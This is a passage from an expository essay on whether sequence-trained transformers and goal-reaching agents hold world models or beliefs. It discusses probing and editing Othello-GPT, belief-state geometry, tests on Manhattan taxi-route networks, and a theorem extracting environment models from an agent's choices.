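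The observer may also ascribe beliefs about an environment other than the one the agent is in. For the doorstop, a very simple imagined world would be enough. This lets the observer describe an agent as wrong about how its surroundings work, which is useful if somebody has moved the agent from its normal environment. But then what the agent's beliefs are about depends even more on the observer.

This freedom has limits, because no regulating set exists for a heater that turns on when the room is hot and off when it is cold, if the good temperatures are still 2 and 3. If the heater is on at 2, the temperature rises to 3, the heater stays on, and the temperature keeps rising. So the theorem identifies a real property of the thermostat, its ability to keep the room within the chosen range, and redescribes it as a set of beliefs. Whether the redescription explains anything depends on the case.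 The thermostat's four-row table already contains everything in the belief map, but we could hardly write down the detective's table, so the beliefs may be the only manageable description we have.

To avoid relying on an observer's choices, Virgo and colleagues suggest studying every possible division into agent and environment together with every possible goal, or finding a numerical measure that ranks some choices above others. They also consider taking the goal from biology. Their good set can include states of the agent as well as states of the environment, so it can cover an animal that regulates its own body temperature. Under the theorem, the animal still has beliefs about its surroundings, because those surroundings affect its temperature. For a living thing, the good set might then consist of all the states in which it continues to exist, so nobody would have to choose a goal for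 it.

Treating continued existence as the standard of success is attractive because it would give an animal a standard that a thermostat lacks, but anything sturdy meets it easily. A doorstop that nobody ever moves or burns also stays within the states in which it exists, so something more would have to distinguish an animal's efforts to stay alive from a doorstop's durability. Theorists of self-maintenance look for the difference in metabolism, by which an organism keeps rebuilding the parts that do the regulating. Virgo and colleagues leave the mathematics of metabolism to future work.

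## Reading the internal states of networks trained on sequences

An observer can ascribe beliefs to a thermostat or a doorstop using only its behaviour and a decision about what counts as success. With an artificial neural network, researchers can also record every number inside it while it runs, search for numbers that vary with something outside the network, change those numbers and see what happens. Nobody chooses a meaning for each state of a neural network before building it, as the designer of the book circuit did, so researchers have to find out what, if anything, the states mean.

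Most of this research uses networks trained on next-token prediction. A token is one item in a sequence, such as a word, part of a word or a move in a game. Given the start of a sequence, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training slightly adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Each layer in turn adds to the numbers in these lists, drawing on the lists for earlier positions, and the final list for the latest position determines the prediction. Researchers use "internal activity" to mean these lists.

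### A board the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with four discs in the centre at the start. A player must place each disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

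Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. In new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

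Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent, so memory of whole games can't explain its accuracy. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, uses this result to argue that Othello-GPT isn't a look-up table, since a table would have no entries for the missing games.

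To find out what the network does instead, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to read a feature of the world from a network's internal activity. Given the 512 numbers from one layer, the probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the numbers, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. Slightly larger, nonlinear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got 26.2 per cent wrong when trained on that layer of an untrained network.

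The researchers then changed the network's activity in small steps until the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a black disc in place of a white one, and let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because otherwise those layers partly restored the original board. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, taking the top eight if eight moves were legal. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network judged against the same altered boards.

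Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without editing. These cases help with a problem left unsolved for the book circuit, whose state might have been about the book or the bell. Similarly, Othello-GPT's activity might be about the board or only about the list of past moves, since the list determines the board. But no legal list of moves leads to an unreachable board, and the edited network still predicted moves that would be legal on it. The board therefore describes the role of this activity better than any legal history does.

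### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached at most about 75 per cent.

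The players normally alternate, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. This is an exclusive-or, like the gate in the book circuit, and a linear probe can't compute one. The nonlinear probes could combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which is probably why they succeeded with the original labels.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activity. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors per position, and removing a disc left 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello network.

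An observer has to think of the right labels, but "mine" and "yours" fit the network far better than "black" and "white" regardless of what the observer chooses. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the original experiments.

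### Many small rules

An accurate encoding of the board doesn't show that the network has learned the rules in the general form people use. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and others found a neuron, one unit of the network, that follows a very specific rule. If A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. They called the network's method a bag of heuristics.

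*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic search for such rules. The researchers tried to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board using a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. Trees only four questions deep predicted the activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the layers that choose legal moves. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern of three squares that makes a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore affect the network's predictions for their own patterns, but the network can usually reach the same answer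 without them.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having an internal model of the board and the rules, and stresses that legality depends on discs across the entire board. This emphasis understates how adequate a patchwork of rules is, because the legality of any one move depends only on the lines through its square, and a network can check these one at a time.

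Many of these small rules take the encoded board as their input, so they don't replace it, but they count against the claim that the network has one general rule for how the board changes. The evidence for a "world model" is strong in the sense of an encoding of the present board and much weaker in the sense of a unified predictor. Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of the game the network often identifies all the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the encoded board still changed the moves correctly in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcut and the encoded board.

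*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches about 7 per cent at move 58. Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games. Linear probes could distinguish these from legal moves, and the network's activity tended to change less from move to move afterwards. A detector based on that change alone ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They don't claim that the change causes anything. They also cite work on a championship-trained version that accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board.

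### An ideal predictor's beliefs

In Othello, the moves completely determine the board. Most sequences leave some uncertainty about the state of the process that produced them, so a good predictor needs to assign probabilities to the possible states. The standard example is a hidden Markov process, which moves randomly between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on those states.

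Suppose a museum is either quiet or busy. Each minute, its turnstile sends a pulse with probability 0.2 if the museum is quiet and 0.8 if it is busy. At the end of the minute, the museum stays in the same condition with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Somebody in the basement sees only the pulses. They consider both conditions equally likely at first, and then a pulse arrives.

| | Quiet | Busy |
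|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pulse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied by the chance of a pulse | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Divided by the total, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After a possible change of condition | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The last row combines the two ways of ending up in each condition. For "quiet", it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. In general, let η be the list of probabilities before a token x, and let T(x) be a table of the probabilities that the process emits x while moving from one given state to another. The new list is

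η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

This list is called a belief state. If no pulse comes in the next minute, the probability of "quiet" rises to 0.57. If the silent minute had come before the pulse, that probability would be 0.43, so the order of the tokens matters as well as their number. An ideal predictor must distinguish two histories whenever they give different probabilities for at least one future sequence, which is a probabilistic version of the Myhill-Nerode condition.

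When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about which state the process is in. For one such process, called Mess3, the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on tokens from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 internal numbers to the ideal belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences before fitting, the mapped points fell in the middle of the triangle instead.

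The fractal is less decisive evidence than it looks. In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear probe therefore can't show which of the two a network encodes.

Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The researchers measured the distances between the network's encodings of the different belief states. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent. The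 network had kept distinctions that would matter only later. However, no single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine activity from all the layers to find it.

Later work examines how networks produce these encodings and how large the encodings need to be. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions, as moving information around the space of possible beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies five simultaneous, independent processes. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only ten in total, and the trained networks keep them separate. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to processes that influence one another, though only in small networks trained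 on artificial data.

### When the probe does the work

A list of Othello moves carries complete information about the board, because the rules determine the board from the moves. So does anything that preserves the list, including the activity of many untrained networks. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves from that activity and work out the board itself, in which case the probe would have learned Othello rather than the network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this worry about probes in general. Because researchers train a probe on the right answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together.

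Rosenschein distinguishes between having information and having it in a usable form. The distinction matters here because a probe may need more or less computation to extract the board state. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe failed to extract it from an untrained network, so the probe can't be doing all the computation itself when it succeeds on the trained one. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe does even less computation than the nonlinear one.

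Even a simple probe's score can mislead. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activity in one of eight directions. The active direction could change only to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and probed it for the ideal belief about which direction was active. The fit explained 49 per cent of the variation, but it also explained 41 per cent in a control network trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the eight kinds of text, and at most eight percentage points came from learning the ring.

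Activity may also contain information that the network hardly uses. Balcells and colleagues gave six publicly available language models 20,000 letters each from 40 hidden processes that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. At the best layers, linear probes explained between 83 and 99 per cent of the variation in the belief states. However, one model's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses just the last three to five letters. For most of the processes and models, a linear readout from an earlier layer predicted better than the model's own output.

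A network might contain such information without using it. To test this, Balcells and colleagues replaced the encoded belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief, whereas inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Since a belief includes probabilities for the next token, the edit may have worked only by changing those. Further edits kept these probabilities fixed and changed the rest of the belief. Probes could detect the change in later layers, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it affected predictions further ahead.

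### Is the editing test circular?

Richens and colleagues object that editing a network to show that it has a world model "risks circular reasoning". A network passes the test if its behaviour adapts suitably when somebody changes the world encoded in it. But Richens and Tom Everitt had already shown that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, or a model of what affects what. Assuming that the network will adapt is therefore much the same as assuming that it already has such a model.

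The circularity objection would succeed if researchers assumed that the network adapts to an edit, but they measure whether it does. The edited Othello network could have kept choosing moves for the original board, or chosen moves that fitted neither board. A test isn't circular just because passing it implies the conclusion. Li and colleagues also trained their probes only to read boards, not to produce successful edits. They wanted to show that the network encodes the present board, whereas Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a predictor of how the world changes. Altering one disc at a time covers far fewer changes than the theorem about causal models requires.

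The charge that researchers assume the representation they are looking for is stronger when an edit to the network's internal state fails. Li and colleagues chose the starting layer for their edits that gave the best results. Balcells and colleagues found that edits in early layers often had little lasting effect because later layers restored the original prediction, and they suggested that the network repairs itself. They may well be right, but if researchers count every success as evidence of a representation and blame every failure on a faulty edit, they have assumed that the representation is there. They can avoid this by deciding in advance which layers and edit strengths will count, and by also reporting the results for the others.

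### A crow at the window

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two players call out their moves but can't see the board. After many games, the crow starts calling out moves itself. On this view, the important question is whether the crow relies on superficial statistics or continuously maintains an internal representation of the board.

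Othello-GPT fits neither side of that contrast neatly. Its small rules are more general than a list of memorised games but less general than the rules of Othello. "Continuously maintains" is also not quite accurate, because a transformer doesn't update one stored board after each move, the way the book circuit updates its register. Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes which discs have just changed colour, but they note that it can't apply these changes one after another through a whole game, because that would take about as many layers as the game has moves. It has to work out the current board mostly from scratch, using the list of moves.

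A criterion based on use gives a clearer answer. The later layers respond to the encoded board and produce suitable moves, so they are a plausible consumer in Millikan's sense. Training also strengthened the encoding because the encoding improved predictions, which is close to Dretske's account of how learning gives a state its function. The people who chose the training task set the standard of success, as with the learning thermostat.

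If the encoding has that function, it should sometimes misrepresent the board even when nobody has edited the encoding. A probe's mistakes alone don't show this, because the fault may lie in the probe. A researcher could instead collect positions where the network chooses an illegal move and check which board the probe reads. If the move would be legal on that board, the network has probably encoded the wrong board and acted on it. If the probe reads the right board, the fault is more likely in one of the small rules that turn the board into moves.

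## A network trained on taxi routes, tested from outside

Probing and editing require access to a network's internal activity. Under the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two states differ only if their legal continuations differ, which suggests a way to test a network using only its predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests and applies them to transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan.

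The true world here is the street map, a finite automaton that the networks are never given. Each training sequence gives a starting junction and a destination, lists moves such as "north" or "south-west", and ends with an arrival marker.

A network can choose legal moves without tracking anything, so the simpler test of checking whether its next move is legal would not be enough. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would choose legally in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

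### Four junctions on one street

Suppose four junctions lie along a two-way street, numbered from west to east, and every ride starts at junction 1. We can ignore destinations.

| Junction | Moving east leads to | Moving west leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (illegal) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (illegal) | 3 |

Suppose a network follows a faulty rule. It allows "west" whenever that is legal, but it stops allowing "east" once the ride contains three moves east, no matter how many moves west came in between. This network never allows an illegal move, since a taxi that has moved east at most twice can't be at junction 4.

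The compression test compares two routes to the same place. The rides "east" and "east, east, west" both end at junction 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. The network accepts "east, east" after the first ride but rejects it after the second, because the second ride has already used two of the three moves east that the network allows. The network therefore fails the test, even though it allows the same next moves after both rides.

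The distinction test compares routes to different places. "East" ends at junction 2 and "east, east" ends at junction 3. Either direction is legal next from both junctions, so only longer continuations can separate them. Leaving out those that merely extend a shorter one, three continuations of up to four moves are legal from junction 2 but not from junction 3:

- east, east
- east, west, east, east
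- west, east, east, east

The network treats "east, east" correctly, but rejects the other two continuations after both rides because each contains three moves east. Its distinction recall, the share of real differences that it reproduces, is therefore 1/3 on these continuations. The network also accepts "west, east, east" only after the first ride, though this continuation is legal after both. This error lowers its distinction precision, the share of the network's own differences that are real.

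Trained networks give every move at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above 1 per cent. For each pair of rides in the Manhattan compression test, they sampled 30 continuations after one ride and checked whether the network accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the network rejected any of them. Compression precision is, in effect, the share of pairs that pass.

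### Directions without a map

The Manhattan map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, counting each direction separately. Vafa and colleagues trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, a second on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random routes. On new rides, each network's top-ranked move was legal nearly every time. The first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination.

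The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Detours at 1% of moves | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
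| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The second network's compression score may be slightly unfair. A route that avoids Broadway is evidence that Broadway was slow when the route was made, so an ideal predictor should sometimes predict different continuations after two rides to the same junction. The first network's score doesn't have this problem, because the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the taxi arrived.

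Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 rides from the third network. Their algorithm kept every junction in its real position and added a false street only when an illegal move required one. The map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they drew a second map from legal rides in which they had mislabelled moves at random, at the network's error rate. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's illegal moves weren't just random errors added to a correct map.

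### The same network from inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and concluded that it does contain a faithful map. At one layer, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of the junctions. They also changed the encoded position to another junction next to the same destination, from which a different move was correct. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that was correct from the new junction, which it never did without the edit.

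The evidence for streets is good but less complete. For 77 per cent of streets, when the researchers inserted a junction into the network's activity and supplied a legal move, the activity for the correct next junction increased the most.

They trace the illegal moves to how the network stores junctions, as thousands of overlapping patterns of activity. If the current junction's pattern weakens, another junction's pattern can be stronger. This is often harmless, because junctions with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. The current junction's pattern was especially weak when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of positions in training but 5.4 per cent on the kind of rides used to draw the map.

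A network can fail the compression test even when its state contains the information that two routes have reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of rides to the same junction and could read the correct junction from the network's activity after both rides in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In those 94 pairs, the network had located the taxi correctly and went wrong later, during the continuation. When they moved the destination further away without changing the original rides, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

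It also weakens the comparison with mislabelled rides. The network tends to err on long, unusual rides and to confuse particular junctions, so randomly changed labels imitate its errors poorly.

Still, the explanation may be incomplete, because strengthening the signal for the correct junction after every move raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. The favourable verdict also does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes, in which only 13 per cent of junctions met the 90 per cent standard.

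Training methods have improved the scores since 2024. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same random routes for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and a network also trained to make its next internal state predictable from its present one and the next move scored 0.71. With random detours at 75 per cent of moves, the first completed 85 per cent of rides validly and the second 95 per cent. Another network, trained to predict several moves ahead, scored only 0.32 on compression but still completed 87 per cent of these rides, so a network with a low compression score can still handle detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports gains on both measures, though with detours at only 1 per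 cent of moves.

### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on synthetic games of random moves scored 0.98 on compression precision, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of the networks' choices, 97 per cent of the synthetic-trained version's games stayed legal, compared with 5 per cent of the championship-trained version's.

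One likely reason is that random players sometimes make every kind of legal move, while champions avoid the bad ones. Training a network only to predict champions' moves therefore does little to make it distinguish terrible moves from illegal ones. However, the synthetic training set was also more than a hundred times larger, and the random taxi routes similarly outnumbered the shortest ones. The contrast suggests that varied data help a network learn the rules, but some or all of the effect may come from the larger amount of data.

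Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, varied both across 24 chess networks. They considered the 1 per cent threshold in the earlier tests arbitrary, so they used only each network's top-ranked move. An automated opponent made legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. A network counted as sound if its top-ranked move was legal after every legal sequence of moves. No network was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets chose a legal move more than 99.7 per cent of the time in ordinary games.

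More data reliably helped, but training on random games didn't have the advantage that the Othello results would suggest. With ordinary next-token training, the strongest opponent provoked an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, and in about 39 per cent against one trained on 16 million human games. The rate for the network trained on human games rose to 86 per cent when each game began with 60 random moves. That network had apparently learned to steer play towards familiar positions, where it made fewer mistakes.

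Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether illegal moves came from a wrongly encoded board. They had the opponent choose moves that made the board decoded by a probe as inaccurate as possible. For networks trained in the ordinary way on the three largest datasets, only 14 to 19 per cent of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. They conclude that the decoded board has little causal connection with the predictions. But their probes were applied to the last layer, and a network may use the board only in earlier layers.

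### Ellipses or forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a different test, because planets don't move through a finite list of states. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a little training on a related task and examined how it generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

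Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to predict this force, but the transformer predicted it badly. The researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions on five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula each time. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

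Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of this failure on how the network received the positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and neighbouring tokens started with unrelated numbers. The researchers instead supplied ordinary coordinates for simpler orbits, and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to its own errors.

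What the network encoded then depended on how much of the past it could use. With 100 earlier positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force less accurately. With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly but the ellipse less accurately. The mathematics makes this unsurprising. If Δt is the short time between observations and a(t) is the planet's acceleration, then

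r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r now stands for the planet's position. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out something close to the acceleration, and so the force, to predict well. With a longer record it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which gave more accurate predictions.

Liu and colleagues think only the force-based version captures the mechanism. The other version still models the orbits as long as every possible world contains one planet circling one sun. If a second star might pass by, the ellipse would no longer predict the orbit reliably, while a force rule could account for the extra star. Their probes don't show that either network would pass the 2025 test, because they measured what the networks encode, not how the networks learn a new task.

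### How accurate must a model be?

A street map with a few errors is still a map, so a network might have a model of Manhattan without passing these tests. Li and colleagues accept that a world model in a real network will be only approximate and may explain only part of the network's behaviour, with cruder rules explaining the rest.

The compression test is strict. If each of the 30 sampled continuations had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail, so a score of 0.50 is compatible with very good agreement on individual continuations. Balogh and Jelasity also object that, in general, a learner can't recover exactly which sequences an automaton accepts from examples alone, although it can in principle learn to produce only legal ones. For example, the four-junction network never allows an illegal move but rejects many legal rides. Their theoretical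 result matters less for Manhattan, because it assumes no limit on the size of the automaton. Only finitely many maps have 4,580 junctions, so enough examples could in principle identify the right one.

Vafa and colleagues reply that the errors matter in practice, because the networks break down under detours. Their reply is convincing for the network trained on shortest routes. Its training rides averaged about 40 moves, so with detours at 1 per cent of moves, roughly a third of similar rides would include at least one, and about that share failed. One wrong turn was apparently often enough to ruin a ride, though a driver with an approximate map should be able to recover from one.

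The reply is much weaker for the network trained on random routes. That network completed 97 per cent of rides even when random detours replaced half its moves, so its score of 0.50 makes its model of the streets look less accurate than it was. How accurate a model must be depends on which rides we judge it by, and this network failed mainly on rides unlike those in its training.

Language models raise the same problem. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people but scored only 0.21 on compression. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests newer models differently, by having them report the complete state of a small simulated world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole state right in 95 per cent of cases after one event and 13 per cent after 64. By comparison, a system with an independent 5 per cent chance of error at each event would avoid all errors over 64 events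 less than 4 per cent of the time. All six models also sometimes gave the right state for a longer history after getting a shorter part of the same history wrong, which is hard to explain if a model carries one stored state forward from event to event.

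## A goal-reaching agent whose choices reveal its environment

The tests on the taxi networks examined which moves a network would accept. An agent that pursues goals provides another kind of evidence because it has to choose between actions, and it will choose well only if its choices fit the probabilities of different outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of how its environment changes. They present the theorem as an answer to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model.

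### What the agent must be able to do

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent has at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always observes the current state. It can reach any state from any other through some series of actions, so it can always recover from a mistake.

Suppose a hotel's delivery robot uses a store room with a sticky door, which opens seven times in ten when the robot pushes it. The state s is standing at the closed door, the action a is pushing, the next state s′ is standing at the open door, and the probability p is 0.7.

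The simplest goals require a certain state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues put these goals in sequence to make larger ones, and call the number of sub-goals in a sequence its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding an engineer may be the better choice.

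The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would repair the machine or reach an engineer 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 does so at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every goal up to some depth d. It assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

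Theorem 1 then states that for d greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimates therefore improve as the agent gets better at its goals or can handle longer ones.

### Ten pushes at a sticky door

To extract the estimate for the door, we give the robot a goal that amounts to a bet. The robot must turn left or right, then push the door ten times, going back to the closed door after each try. If it turns left, it achieves the goal only if the door opens at most k times, where k is a number we choose; if it turns right, only if the door opens more than k times.

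There is no time limit, and the robot can get back to the door from anywhere, so its chance of winning depends only on which way it turns and on p. With p = 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

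The best first move changes from right to left at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts a half from the 7 before dividing, which matters less as the number of tries grows. We only need the robot's first move for each k, so it never has to touch the door.

If an optimal agent switches at k = 7, the probability could be anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.74. A much worse agent would reveal just as much here. Turning right at k = 7 wins 38 per cent of the time, while the better choice wins 62 per cent of the time. That is a failure rate of 38 per cent, so any agent with a lower failure rate has to switch at the same place.

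Each push adds two sub-goals to the sequence, pushing the door and seeing the result, and the first turn adds one more. A sequence with ten pushes therefore has a depth of 21. For an optimal agent, the theorem's general bound at that depth allows an error of about 0.14, which is looser than the range we just found. With 1,000 pushes, it allows about 0.014.

The robot has to place these bets before its first push, so looking at the door doesn't help. This is the theorem's best argument against Brooks. His robots could check whether a door was open, but no sensor reading shows how often it will open over the next ten tries. A robot that keeps pushing until it gets through can still be useful without having the odds right. The theorem concerns agents that choose well at the first attempt, and Richens and colleagues accept that where nobody can learn an adequate model in advance, an agent will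 need to learn as it goes.

### Why depth matters

Suppose the robot acts as if the door opened only six times in ten. In the ten-push bets it turns left at k = 6 and wins 35 per cent of the time, when turning right would have won 65 per cent. With 100 pushes, it turns left at k = 60. The door opens at most 60 times in only about 2 per cent of such runs, so the robot loses almost every time. The same false estimate makes the robot lose more often as the bets get longer, so an agent that keeps its failure rate low on very long bets can't have an estimate this far off.

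An agent's choices reveal less about rare events. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, an optimal agent will bet that ten tries set off no alarms, and so will an agent that treats the alarm as impossible. Their bets differ only when there are about 69 tries or more, because at least one alarm is then more likely than none. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals may have incomplete models, particularly of less likely transitions.

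At the other extreme, the bound is zero when p is 0 or 1. An agent that bets on an impossible transition never wins, so any limit on its failure rate below 100 per cent rules out such a bet. In a world like the Manhattan street map, where every legal move has only one possible result, even a poor agent would reveal the whole map if it met the theorem's conditions.

Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no limits on any single transition probability. If the robot's goal is to have the door open at the next step, it only needs to choose the action most likely to open it. Pushing may be better than knocking whether pushing works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent.

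The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the policy is optimal whatever those effects are. The policy is therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 of moving from s to s′.

The theorem is correct, but it's easy to read too much into it. A myopic policy still carries information about how the probabilities rank. If an optimal robot pushes when it could have knocked, pushing is at least as likely as knocking to open the door. That is much less than a predictor would give us, but more than we learn from a regulator that takes the same action in every state, which Conant and Ashby would still call a model.

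### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, repeating the training ten times at each number of steps with different random experience.

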